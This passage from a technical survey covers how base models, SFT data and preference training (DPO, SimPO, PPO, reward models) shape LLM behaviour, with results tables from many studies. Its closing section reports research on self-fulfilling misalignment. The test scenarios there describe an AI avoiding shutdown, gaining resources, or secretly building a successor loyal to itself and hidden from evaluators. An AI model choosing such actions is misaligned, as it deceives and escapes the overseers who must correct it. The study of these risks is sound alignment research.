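| Llama 3 8B, open SFT data | 6.2 | 12.2 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 26.0 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 44.7 |
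| Mistral 7B, open SFT data | 8.4 | 14.7 | 15.1 | 21.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 17.1 | 24.5 | 26.8 | 32.1 |

SimPO, which uses no reference model, outperformed DPO and ORPO in every comparison, so preference training doesn't need one. Whether DPO beats ORPO depends on tuning. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, DPO scored above ORPO's published 14.7 with β = 0.01 and below it with the usual β = 0.1.

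The starting checkpoint still influenced results when training used no reference model. The two Llama checkpoints were 19.8 points apart before preference training and 22.7 points apart after SimPO. The gap between the Mistral checkpoints also grew, from 8.7 to 10.6 points. These comparisons don't isolate the checkpoint's effect, because the Instruct models trained on pairs of their own responses, while the others trained on pairs from UltraFeedback. Meng and colleagues think both the better checkpoints and the better data contributed.

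Two other findings from Meng and colleagues support the same conclusion. SimPO has no penalty for moving away from the starting checkpoint, yet the KL divergence from it stayed fairly small. They attribute this to a low learning rate, varied data, and the tendency of language models to learn new things without losing old ones. ORPO can train a base model directly, but it gave better results when it started from an SFT checkpoint.

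### Moving the reference model

Another option is to keep the reference model but update it toward the model being trained. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, tried two ways. One blends some of the trained model's current weights into the reference model at every step, and the other replaces the reference model with the current model at fixed intervals.

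One experiment used Meng and colleagues' setup but replaced the reference model every 32 steps. The Llama checkpoint with open SFT data scored 27.7, compared with 18.2 for ordinary DPO. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved less, from 40.3 to 42.8, and didn't improve on a harder benchmark. The gap between the two checkpoints shrank from 22.1 points to 15.1, so the fixed reference model seems to have been holding the weaker checkpoint back. The DPO scores come from Meng and colleagues' paper instead of fresh runs, but that is unlikely to explain a 9.5-point difference.

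In theory, resetting the reference lets the model move farther from the SFT checkpoint. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether this does harm. They trained Pythia 2.8B at various β values and had GPT-4 rate its answers to provocative prompts for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness. Near the SFT checkpoint, fixed and moving references did about equally well. As the KL divergence grew, ratings began to fall sooner with a fixed reference and reached a higher peak with a moving one. Lowering β alone couldn't match this, so a long distance from the SFT checkpoint is not harmful in itself.

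Gorbatovski and colleagues suspect that DPO's signal fades as training separates the two responses in a pair. If both responses have been losing probability to text outside the dataset, the fading signal makes that hard to undo. Resetting the reference model restores the signal.

Reinforcement learning recipes without a KL penalty can still have a trust region, which limits how far an update may move the model from the version that generated the latest samples. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that training without a trust region collapsed even at very small learning rates. Small mismatches built up between the probabilities used in training and those used for sampling. Training also collapsed when the trust region was centered on recalculated probabilities instead of the sampling probabilities.

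A trust region moves with the model, so it limits how fast the model changes but not how far it can move in total. Stable training seems to need some limit of this kind, but the limit doesn't have to keep the model close to its SFT checkpoint. The checkpoint still matters because it determines the coverage at the start of training.

### Whether a better SFT score predicts a better final model

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes SFT quality as the ceiling for reinforcement learning because of the need for coverage. Developers often also assume that the SFT checkpoint with the best score will still be the best after reinforcement learning.

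Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, using hundreds of models and more than a million GPU hours. They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct, Mistral NeMo 12B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Base different amounts and kinds of SFT on worked math solutions. They then ran GRPO on more math problems and measured average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

Checkpoints with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often produced better final models, but there were serious exceptions. Eight passes over the same SFT examples produced a better checkpoint than two passes, but a worse model after reinforcement learning. Training on only the shortest solutions raised SFT scores quickly but led to worse final models than training on a random selection. For Qwen3, repeated SFT raised the checkpoint's score well above the base model's but lowered the score after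 reinforcement learning. Across one set of Llama checkpoints, the SFT score explained only 43% of the variation in final performance.

Pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts at a problem is correct, was a better predictor. Suppose one checkpoint always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves every problem 30% of the time. The first has a higher average score (50% versus 30%) but a lower pass@64 (50% versus almost 100%). Reinforcement learning can reward correct attempts by the second checkpoint on every problem, but by the first on only half of them.

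Kang and colleagues measured how well each score ranked the checkpoints by final performance, where 1 is a perfect match. The result was 0.69 to 0.78 for the ordinary SFT score and 0.92 to 0.98 for pass@64. When the checkpoints had trained on the same dataset for different lengths of time, the loss on held-out SFT examples ranked them nearly as well as pass@64. This loss eventually rises as a model overfits, even while the model's benchmark score is still improving.

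Pass@64 measures coverage, so this is good evidence that coverage matters in reinforcement learning as well as in best-of-N sampling. The evidence comes from math problems with right and wrong answers, and Kang and colleagues leave open whether the same holds for DPO. It also doesn't address the values a model may pick up from its SFT data.

### When a model's own responses make better data

For DPO, the starting checkpoint affects which preference data work best. Data are on-policy if the model being trained generated the responses, and off-policy if they came from elsewhere. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, show in a simplified model that frequent high-quality responses strengthen DPO's learning signal. They take this as support for sampling new responses during training, though a weak model may not generate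 many good ones.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, compared on-policy and off-policy data over two rounds of DPO. They used Llama 3 8B Instruct, a Zephyr SFT checkpoint built on Mistral 7B, and Microsoft's 2.7-billion-parameter Phi-2. All the prompts and the off-policy responses came from UltraFeedback, and the preference model PairRM labeled every pair.

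| Data in each round | Llama 3 | Zephyr | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| Off-policy | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| On-policy | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Off-policy, then off-policy | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Off-policy, then on-policy | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| On-policy, then off-policy | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| On-policy, then on-policy | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

Llama 3 always did better with its own responses. Phi-2 always did better with UltraFeedback's, though its differences are small enough that some may be noise. Zephyr scored 11 points higher when it trained on UltraFeedback's responses first and its own afterwards than when the order was reversed. *InCo-DPO* had found a similar split between SFT checkpoints and models with more post-training. Zephyr's results also show that a single model can switch from one group to the other during training.

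Sun and colleagues think a model first needs diverse responses to learn what raters like, and later needs high-quality ones to refine its own. To test this, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama 3's responses added 5.4 points and UltraFeedback's added 12.7. In the second round, after a first round on UltraFeedback, Llama 3's responses added 8.6 points and UltraFeedback's added 3.0. Quality alone can't explain the reversal, because Llama 3's responses were better in both rounds.

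Sun and colleagues also propose a quick way to choose the data. A developer uses PairRM to compare the model's responses with the dataset's, then trains on whichever set wins more often. Before training, Llama 3's own responses won 62% of these comparisons, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. The rule picked the better data in eight of nine cases. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses. Its responses then beat UltraFeedback's 58% of the time, but training on UltraFeedback's still improved it more.

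## Experiments that swap base models while keeping the fine-tuning data

Meng and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of the starting checkpoint from that of the preference pairs, because both differ. Researchers can separate the two with a crossed design, which in its simplest form involves training each of two base models on each of two datasets and comparing the four results.

Suppose the four models get these scores on a test of some trait:

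| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model A | 10 | 14 |
| Base model B | 30 | 34 |

Changing the base model moves the score by 20 with either dataset, and changing the dataset moves it by 4 with either base model, so the base model matters more. But if the bottom-right score were 20, the second dataset would strengthen the trait in model A and weaken it in model B. Statisticians call this an interaction, and it means the dataset has no single effect to compare with the base model's.

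The result also depends on which models and datasets the researchers choose. If the datasets are similar and the base models are very different, the choice of dataset will seem to matter little. Base models differ in architecture, size and tokenization as well as in pretraining text, so a crossed experiment can show that the base model matters, but measuring how much the text contributes requires changing the pretraining corpus itself.

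### Crossing model sizes without training

An early version of this idea needed no new training at all. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, combined the pretraining of a model of one size with the fine-tuning of a model of another. They compared a small chat model's probability for each token with the probability its own base model gave, and applied the difference to a large base model:

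$$\log\pi(y)=\log\pi^{\text{70B}}_{\text{base}}(y)+\big[\log\pi^{\text{7B}}_{\text{chat}}(y)-\log\pi^{\text{7B}}_{\text{base}}(y)\big]+\text{constant}$$

This is the formula for the optimal policy again, with the large base model as the reference model and the term in brackets as the reward divided by β.

One example is the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model answers with a place but names the wrong city. The large base model has the right facts but may give his year of birth instead. The combination gives the right city.

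Mitchell and colleagues varied the scale of pretraining and fine-tuning separately, using two generations of Llama and Falcon, a family of models with up to 180 billion parameters. They used GPT-4 to judge answers to 256 everyday requests and 256 factual questions. Combining large-scale pretraining with small-scale fine-tuning produced almost 70% of the improvement in factual accuracy that a large chat model has over a small one. The reverse combination improved helpfulness more.

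These results fit the common view that models gain knowledge in pretraining and learn how to answer in fine-tuning. The factuality scores are rough, though. GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained an error, although GPT-4 was usually right when they disagreed. The experiments also varied model size within a family, so they compare different amounts of pretraining and can't show the effect of a different kind of pretraining.

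### Cognitive biases in OLMo and T5

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, crossed two unrelated base models with two SFT datasets to find out where language models get cognitive biases. These are systematic errors of judgment that psychologists have documented in people, such as belief bias, the tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion is believable.

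The base models were OLMo-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, and Google's T5-11B. Their developers had fine-tuned them on different data, and some of their biases had moved in opposite directions. On one test of belief bias, where scores run from −1 to 1, T5's score rose from −0.03 to 0.50 after training on Flan, a collection of more than a thousand language tasks. OLMo's fell from 0.04 to −0.32 after training on Tulu-2, a set of conversations between users and assistants. If the data caused this difference, swapping the datasets should reverse it.

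Itzhak and colleagues trained both base models on both datasets, after cutting Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000 to match the size of Tulu-2. They trained each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples, for a total of twelve models. They measured 32 biases by comparing each model's answers to two versions of a question. For anchoring bias, one version asks how much of a budget to allocate, and the other first asks whether the allocation should exceed 74%. A model that allocates more in the second case gets a positive score.

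Swapping the datasets mostly didn't reverse the biases. On the two biases the researchers had picked for their contrast, most OLMo-based models stayed negative and most T5-based models stayed positive, whichever dataset they had trained on.

To compare all 32 biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point and asked which label sorted the points into better groups. One of their measures was the silhouette score. Let *a* be a model's average distance from the other models in its group and *b* its average distance from the models in the other group. The model's silhouette is

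$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

and the score for a grouping is the average over all models. A score of 1 would mean tight groups far apart, and 0 means that models are no closer to their own group than to the other one.

| Models grouped by | Silhouette score | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| SFT dataset | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
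| Random labels | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping the models by base model separated them better than grouping them by dataset. It scored 0.104, and an algorithm that searched for two groups without seeing any labels scored the same. But this is a weak score. Models with different base models were only about 12% farther apart than models that shared one, compared with 4% for datasets and 1% for random labels.

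The paper also compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. Converted into shares for a set of this size, the results show that the base model accounts for roughly 20% of the variation in bias scores, the dataset for 13%, and random labels for 9%. Most of the variation therefore comes from neither the base model nor the dataset alone. Some of it must be chance, because retraining OLMo and T5 on their original datasets and averaging over three seeds produced bias scores that correlated only moderately with those of the developers' own versions, at 0.49 and 0.59.

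The base model's lead also shrinks when the analysis scores each of the 200 scenarios that test a bias separately. The silhouette scores were 0.066 for base models and 0.034 for datasets, both clearly better than chance. So the conclusion that pretraining is the main source of these biases means only that it matters more than the SFT data, not that it fixes most of a model's bias profile.

Two features of the experiment could exaggerate the base model's role. It used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, so it may leave more of the base model's behavior in place than full fine-tuning would. The researchers checked that their LoRA models achieved at least 85% of the original versions' gains on MMLU, a test of knowledge, but a model could pass that check even if its biases shifted less than they would under full fine-tuning. OLMo and T5 also have very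 different architectures. T5 reads the prompt with one network and writes the response with another, while OLMo uses a single network for both, as nearly all current chat models do.

A smaller replication avoids both problems. Itzhak and colleagues used six models that other developers had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B or Mistral 7B, which have similar designs. The fine-tuning data was either Tulu-2 or conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. Grouping by base model again worked better than grouping by dataset. However, the developers didn't follow a common training recipe, and six models is a small sample.

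Both comparisons involve only supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The relative influence of the base model and the fine-tuning data may differ for other behavior, since some SFT datasets have shifted the values of two model families in much the same way.

### Politeness after DPO and PPO

Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, tested all eight combinations of two starting models, two preference datasets and two training methods. The starting models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The datasets were UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, Anthropic's comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. The training methods were DPO and PPO.

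The researchers measured how each model trades honesty against kindness. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, and a friend who thinks it deserves one star out of five has to comment on it. The model picks from four adjectives and their negations.

To interpret the choices, Murthy and colleagues used a model of polite speech that psychologists had developed for people. It assumes that a speaker has three goals: to convey the truth, to make the listener feel good, and to come across in a certain way. Each possible remark *u* has a total utility of

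$$U(u)=\omega_{\text{inf}}U_{\text{inf}}(u)+\omega_{\text{soc}}U_{\text{soc}}(u)+\omega_{\text{pre}}U_{\text{pre}}(u)$$

and the speaker chooses remarks with higher utility more often. The weights ω show how much each goal matters to the speaker. A further number, φ, describes the impression the speaker wants to give, from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative. The researchers worked backwards from each language model's choices to the values that best explain them. The approach can make sense of indirect remarks. People who want to be both honest and kind about a terrible cake tend to say something like "not amazing", which is true but spares the baker's feelings.

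Models trained from Qwen put more weight on conveying the truth, and less on how they came across, than those trained from Llama. This held for both datasets and both training methods. The Qwen models also generally put less weight on the listener's feelings, though this difference was smaller.

As expected from the datasets' contents, UltraFeedback, which rewards following instructions and telling the truth, gave both models a higher weight on information than HH-RLHF did. HH-RLHF gave both a higher weight on the listener's feelings, most clearly under DPO. This resembles the first version of the made-up table above, in which a dataset shifts both models in the same direction and leaves a gap between them. Most of the movement came in the first quarter of preference training, and the models didn't converge afterwards.

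The choice between DPO and PPO mattered little for the three weights, but it did matter for φ. Under PPO, all four combinations of model and dataset ended up near 0.7. Under DPO, Qwen went almost to 1 with both datasets, while Llama stayed more balanced. The same analysis of people's choices gave a φ of 0.49 when they were trying to be informative and 0.37 when they were trying to be kind.

Murthy and colleagues conclude that the starting model may matter more than the dataset or the training method. They present these results as curves over the course of training, without a single effect size for each factor, so the ranking depends on how far apart the curves look. They also use "base model" loosely, since the makers of both starting models had already post-trained them. Some of Qwen's preference for information could come from Alibaba's post-training.

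The PPO runs are a weak test of the preference data. They all used the same reward model, ArmoRM, which other researchers had already trained on parts of both datasets. Switching from UltraFeedback to HH-RLHF therefore changed the prompts and the examples for a preliminary round of SFT, but not the reward model. The DPO runs learned directly from the comparisons, so they are better evidence of the data's effect.

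### Scoring every possible one-word answer

Reward models offer a more precise way to compare base models, because their scores don't depend on sampling. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) used ten reward models to score answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored every token in its vocabulary, which has about 128,000 tokens for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma. The scores give a complete ranking of one-token answers, including ones that a chat model would almost never produce.

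This is the source of the contrast between "Love" for Gemma and "Freedom" for Llama. The two reward models differed well beyond these first choices. The Gemma-based model's top answers included "wonder", "hope" and "sonder" (the realization that strangers have lives as complex as one's own), while the Llama-based model preferred "opportunity" and "discovery". The Gemma-based model ranked slurs and words for violence lowest, while the Llama-based model's lowest-ranked answers were mostly fragments of computer code.

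To see what explains such differences, Christian and colleagues calculated how similarly each pair of reward models ranked the tokens, then tested whether pairs with the same base model were more alike. Base model alone explained 27% of the variation in similarity (R² = 0.27), which is the share mentioned earlier.

That figure may include the effects of other differences between the models. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked among the top five on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. All six Llama-based models had 8 billion or fewer and ranked between 10th and 20th. When the analysis also included similarity in benchmark rank, base model and rank together explained 80% of the variance, but the coefficient for base model was only 0.05, versus 0.69 for rank.

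This doesn't prove that the base model is unimportant. A reward model may rank highly because its base model is good, and controlling for rank would then remove part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure. Comparing ten existing models can't settle which interpretation is right, but training new reward models from different base models on the same data can.

### Training reward models on the same preferences

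Christian and colleagues (2026) trained such reward models themselves, and the gap between Gemma and Llama appeared again. They also extended the token search to 54 versions of the question, half of which asked for the worst thing instead of the best. The pattern reversed when the question asked for the worst thing, with Llama-based models ranking words about relationships higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranking words about achievement higher. The models therefore differ in what they treat as good, and not just in which words they score highly regardless of the question.

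The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which is medium by the usual standards in psychology. They extend to the highest-scoring tokens, which matter most for training because reinforcement learning pushes a model toward high-scoring responses. In the Gemma-based models, an average of five of the ten highest-scoring tokens concerned relationships and none concerned achievement. In the Llama-based models, an average of 3.7 concerned relationships and 2.3 concerned achievement.

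The same contrast exists in the chat models. Christian and colleagues compared each of seven Llama 3 models, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, with each of three Gemma 2 models, from 2 to 27 billion. They measured how much more probability one model gave to a word than the other did, with more weight on words that at least one of them might produce. In all 21 comparisons, the Llama model favored "Freedom" and the Gemma model favored "Love". The gap generally grew with model size, so there is no sign that larger models from different developers converge on the same values.

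Preference training narrowed the gap between the two reward models by changing the scores of both. The Gemma-based model's scores rose for words such as "choice" and fell for "neighbors" and "volunteers", while the Llama-based model's scores rose for "families" and fell for "decision". The number of preference pairs mattered more than which of two collections they came from.

The gap between Gemma and Llama largely closed at around 100,000 pairs, but Qwen's gap with both did not. A reward model built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favored words about relationships even more strongly than the Gemma-based one. During training on 77,000 pairs, its gap with the Llama-based model didn't narrow and may have widened. Roughly 100,000 pairs was therefore enough to largely close the gap between one pair of small models on one dimension of values, in an experiment that also used LoRA, but it isn't a general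 threshold for erasing a base model's influence.

### A second route for the base model's influence

These results matter for the theory, which treats the reward as a summary of what raters want. If a reward model also carries leanings from its own base model, the reward difference between two responses has two parts, and the formula for the trained model becomes

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}+\frac{\Delta_{\text{raters}}+\Delta_{\text{inherited}}}{\beta}$$

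The first term on the right is the familiar influence of the reference model. The reference model also has influence through the inherited part of the reward, which a lower β magnifies.

Suppose the reward model inherits a difference of 0.1 in favor of A. If raters had no preference between A and B, it would predict that they choose A 52.5% of the time, an error that would be hard to notice. At β = 1, the inherited difference multiplies the trained model's odds of giving A by only 1.1. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by 2.7, and at β = 0.05 by 7.4. A developer who weakens the KL penalty to escape the starting model's leanings can therefore reintroduce them through the reward model, if both models have the same base.

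When the reward model and the model being trained have different base models, the reward model can instead introduce the leanings of a model that the developer never meant to train. This may have happened in Murthy and colleagues' PPO runs, which used ArmoRM to score responses. ArmoRM is one of the ten reward models in Christian and colleagues' study, and its base model is Llama 3 8B. The Qwen models were therefore trained on scores from a Llama-based reward model, with a very weak KL penalty. That could help explain why Qwen and Llama ended up with a similar φ under PPO but not under DPO, which has no separate reward model. Repeating the PPO runs with a reward model built on Qwen would test this.

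It is still unclear how much the second route matters in practice. Christian and colleagues infer an effect on chat models from the single words that reward models score highest, but chat models usually write much longer responses. They do note that searches for high-scoring answers of several tokens showed the same kinds of differences.

### Dialect bias after the same preference training

Preference datasets barely cover many kinds of behavior, and one might expect the base model to matter most for those. In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) studied one such behavior, bias against speakers of African American English. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with DPO on HH-RLHF, whose comparisons are meant to make a model less harmful in general but don't target dialect.

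The researchers give the model a remark in African American English or Standard American English, followed by "He is", without mentioning race. They then record the probability it assigns to various traits as the next word. For each trait, they take the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after African American English to its probability after Standard American English, and average these values over many remarks. A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English.

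Before preference training, Llama 3 associated very unfavorable and very favorable traits with African American English and neutral ones with Standard American English. Mistral showed a different pattern. DPO on the same data changed neither pattern much. The associations were easier to change in a separate test that named racial groups explicitly.

The table shows the average change in trait scores after DPO, followed by the spread of the changes. The remarks in the two dialects have the same meaning in the first column and are unrelated in the second.

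| Starting model | Same meaning | Unrelated remarks | Race named openly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.175 ± 0.031 | −0.026 ± 0.201 | −0.365 ± 0.232 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT | 0.053 ± 0.005 | 0.044 ± 0.005 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 ± 0.003 | −0.028 ± 0.007 | −0.116 ± 0.029 |

A change of 0.175 means that the traits were about 19% more probable after African American English than after Standard American English. The spread matters as much as the average, because large changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average. With unrelated remarks, Llama 3 and Mistral have nearly the same average change, but individual traits changed far more in Llama 3.

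Running SFT before DPO made Llama 3's associations much harder to change, which Barnhart and colleagues describe as calcifying the bias. This may be partly because DPO on a raw base model also has to train it to respond like an assistant, which could disturb many word probabilities that have nothing to do with dialect. Barnhart and colleagues also warn that their training settings may have suited one model better than the other, which could account for some of the difference between Llama and Mistral.

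Only Llama 3 was trained on other preference data, so the design was not fully crossed. Its pattern also stayed largely intact after training on two alternative datasets and after a longer run on HH-RLHF. Translating the HH-RLHF pairs into African American English had more effect, changing the average shift with unrelated remarks from −0.026 to 0.257. Preference data can therefore shift these associations when the dialect appears in the data. However, the model moved toward associating traits of all kinds with African American English rather than toward treating the dialects equally.

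Meta's Llama 3 Instruct, which went through far more post-training, had perhaps the most even pattern across favorable and unfavorable traits, but it associated nearly all of them more with Standard American English. Extensive post-training can evidently change a base model's biases, although here it seems to have replaced one bias with another.

### The same preference pairs in different models

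So far, the datasets in these experiments have mostly changed different models in similar ways. But Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, argue that an individual preference pair may help one model and harm another.

One way to estimate a training pair's value is to measure its influence on held-out pairs. Training on a pair changes the model's weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on that pair. The pair's influence is positive if the same change would also reduce the loss on the held-out pairs, and negative if it would increase that loss. The best direction depends on the model's current weights, so by this measure a pair's value depends on the model. Experiments need to test whether the value varies enough between models to matter.

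In trials with small Qwen and Llama models, preference pairs with medium influence were the most useful. Low-influence pairs worsened performance on held-out data, and high-influence pairs led to overfitting. Calculating exact influence is slow, so Zhang and colleagues devised a faster approximation and used it to select pairs from UltraFeedback separately for each model. They compared this with choosing pairs at random and with filtering them by GPT-4's scores, which gives every model the same data. The table shows each model's win rate (%) after DPO against its own SFT checkpoint.

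| Preference pairs | Llama 3.1 8B: AlpacaEval | Llama 3.1 8B: Vicuna-Bench | Qwen3 8B: AlpacaEval | Qwen3 8B: Vicuna-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 78.4 | 73.8 | 63.9 | 62.1 |
| Random 64% | 75.9 | 68.1 | 64.1 | 58.9 |
| 64% filtered by GPT-4 scores | 81.1 | 80.3 | 63.8 | 52.2 |
| 64% selected for the model | 87.1 | 86.9 | 71.5 | 67.2 |

On Vicuna-Bench, GPT-4's filter raised Llama's win rate by almost 7 points and lowered Qwen's by 10. This is the clearest case of the same data helping one model and harming another, but Vicuna-Bench has only 80 questions. The AlpacaEval result is safer to rely on because that benchmark has about ten times as many. There, the filter raised Llama's score by nearly 3 points and made no difference to Qwen's. Qwen started from a much stronger SFT checkpoint, which left it less room to improve.

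Selecting pairs for each model worked better in every column than using all the pairs. The pairs selected for different models overlapped only partly, and they overlapped more within Pythia, a family of research models, than between families. A pair's value therefore seems to depend partly on what models in a family share, such as their pretraining data.

The pairs that the method rejected were mostly less useful rather than harmful. When trained only on its rejected pairs, Llama still beat its SFT checkpoint 61% of the time on AlpacaEval, and Qwen did so 58% of the time. Qwen fell below its SFT checkpoint only on Vicuna-Bench, where it won 47% of the time.

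## Experiments that change the pretraining data

Swapping one base model for another changes more than the training text. To isolate the text's effect, researchers can train the same architecture several times from scratch, change one part of the corpus, and give every version the same post-training. Any difference between the finished models then comes from the text or from chance. Chance is unusually hard to rule out because pretraining is so expensive that researchers rarely repeat a run. The cost also keeps the models small. In the best-known study of this kind, each model had 6.9 billion parameters and took about 20,000 GPU hours to train, which cost roughly $35,000.

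### Feedback during pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) ran an early experiment of this kind in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. They asked whether a model should learn human preferences from the start, instead of imitating the web first and unlearning parts of it later. Their models had only 124 million parameters and trained on 3.3 billion tokens. In each of three experiments, an automatic scorer rated every sentence or line of the training text for a single fault: toxicity, personal information, or badly formatted Python code.

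The most successful method, conditional training, put a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment of the training text. The model still learned from the bad text, but it learned to produce such text after the "bad" marker, so the researchers sampled from it using the "good" marker. The samples had an average toxicity score of 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. Discarding the bad documents also reduced undesirable output, but on two of the three tasks it harmed the model's general abilities more than any other method.

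Korbak and colleagues also tried introducing the feedback partway through the pretraining of ordinary models. On personal information, the fault score was 0.0013 with feedback throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half, and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. Models that received feedback later also received less of it, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of timing from that of amount. It also doesn't compare early feedback with RLHF. The team tried reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but left it out because its results were worse than those of supervised fine-tuning.

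### Documents about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied a more specific concern, which they call self-fulfilling misalignment. The web has a lot of writing, from science fiction to safety research, about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model that learns from this text how an AI behaves may then behave that way when a developer tells it that it is an AI. They use the term "alignment prior" for the distribution of aligned and misaligned behavior that a base model draws on when asked to act as a given persona.

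The study compared four models, each trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining. The first model had the ordinary corpus. The second had the same corpus after a keyword filter removed documents about AI, which made up about 9% of the web text. The other two had the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI chooses the misaligned action in one model's documents and the aligned action in the other's. The synthetic documents included news articles, research papers and film plots.

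The test has 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one, the model designs its successor and can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or make it loyal to the model's own values and hide this from evaluators. The misaligned option always has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from texts on AI safety. For the 2,671 main questions, the researchers generated thousands of documents about similar scenarios. They generated none for the 1,503 held-out questions, which come from a textbook and test whether the effect extends to new scenarios.

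All the models then went through SFT on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 preference pairs. The table shows how often (%) each model chose the misaligned action. It includes four more models that were trained on the synthetic documents only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the end. The post-trained models had a prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

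| Change to the corpus | Base: main questions | Base: held-out | Post-trained: main questions | Post-trained: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 | 31.3 |
| AI documents removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 | 23.1 |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 | 14.5 |
| Misaligned AIs added in midtraining | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 | 38.0 |
| Misaligned AIs added at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 | 38.1 |
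| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 | 7.1 |
| Aligned AIs added in midtraining | 6.0 | 4.3 | 13.8 | 13.3 |
| Aligned AIs added at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 8.7 |

Adding documents about aligned AIs throughout pretraining cut the base model's misalignment rate from 45% to 9%. After identical post-training, that model was still at 9%, while the model pretrained without those documents had fallen to 34%, so about two-thirds of the difference remained. Results on the held-out questions followed much the same pattern.

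However, the DPO stage may have been a weak test of persistence. It used β = 5, fifty times the common setting of 0.1. A β this large would have kept the model very close to its SFT checkpoint, unless the loss averaged over tokens, which calls for larger values.

The ordinary base model's score of 45% may mean that it had no firm expectation of what an AI would do, rather than that the web had taught it to expect misalignment. Guessing between the two options gives 50%. Always picking the first option also gives 50%, because the researchers asked each question with the options in both orders, and the ordinary model had the strongest bias toward an option's position. Guessing can't explain a score of 9%, or the scores of 67% and 74% for models trained on the misaligned documents late.

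Another problem is that the filter removed ordinary articles on machine learning along with stories about rogue robots, so the drop from 45% to 31% can't be attributed specifically to removing negative portrayals.

Developers can also reach low rates of misalignment without the aligned documents. Tice and colleagues gave the same test to Olmo 2 7B and Olmo 3 7B, two finished models from the Allen Institute for AI. With the same prompt, the models chose the misaligned action on 8% and 13% of the main questions, respectively. It is unclear how much the aligned documents would improve training recipes like the Allen Institute's.

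### Early or late

The late runs used at most about a tenth as many synthetic tokens but changed the base models more. After post-training, adding aligned documents only at the end of pretraining worked as well as adding them throughout, with both models at 9%. Without a system prompt, the model given the documents throughout did slightly better, at 13% versus 15%. Adding documents late also lets developers try different ones on an existing base model without repeating its pretraining.

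The model trained on misaligned documents throughout had a misalignment rate of 21% after post-training, well below the ordinary model's 34%, while the models that got them late ended up at 42% and 43%. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behavior may make it easier for post-training to correct. But this model's rate had already fallen substantially early in midtraining, before post-training began and while the corpus still contained the same proportion of misaligned documents. The researchers have no clear explanation for that drop. They did only one run per condition, so the result may be a quirk of that run.

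Stories with virtuous AI characters in everyday settings reduced misaligned choices much less than the scenario documents did. Tice and colleagues think this may be mainly because the scenario documents closely resemble the test questions. If so, a model that scores well on the questions may not behave as well in other situations.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

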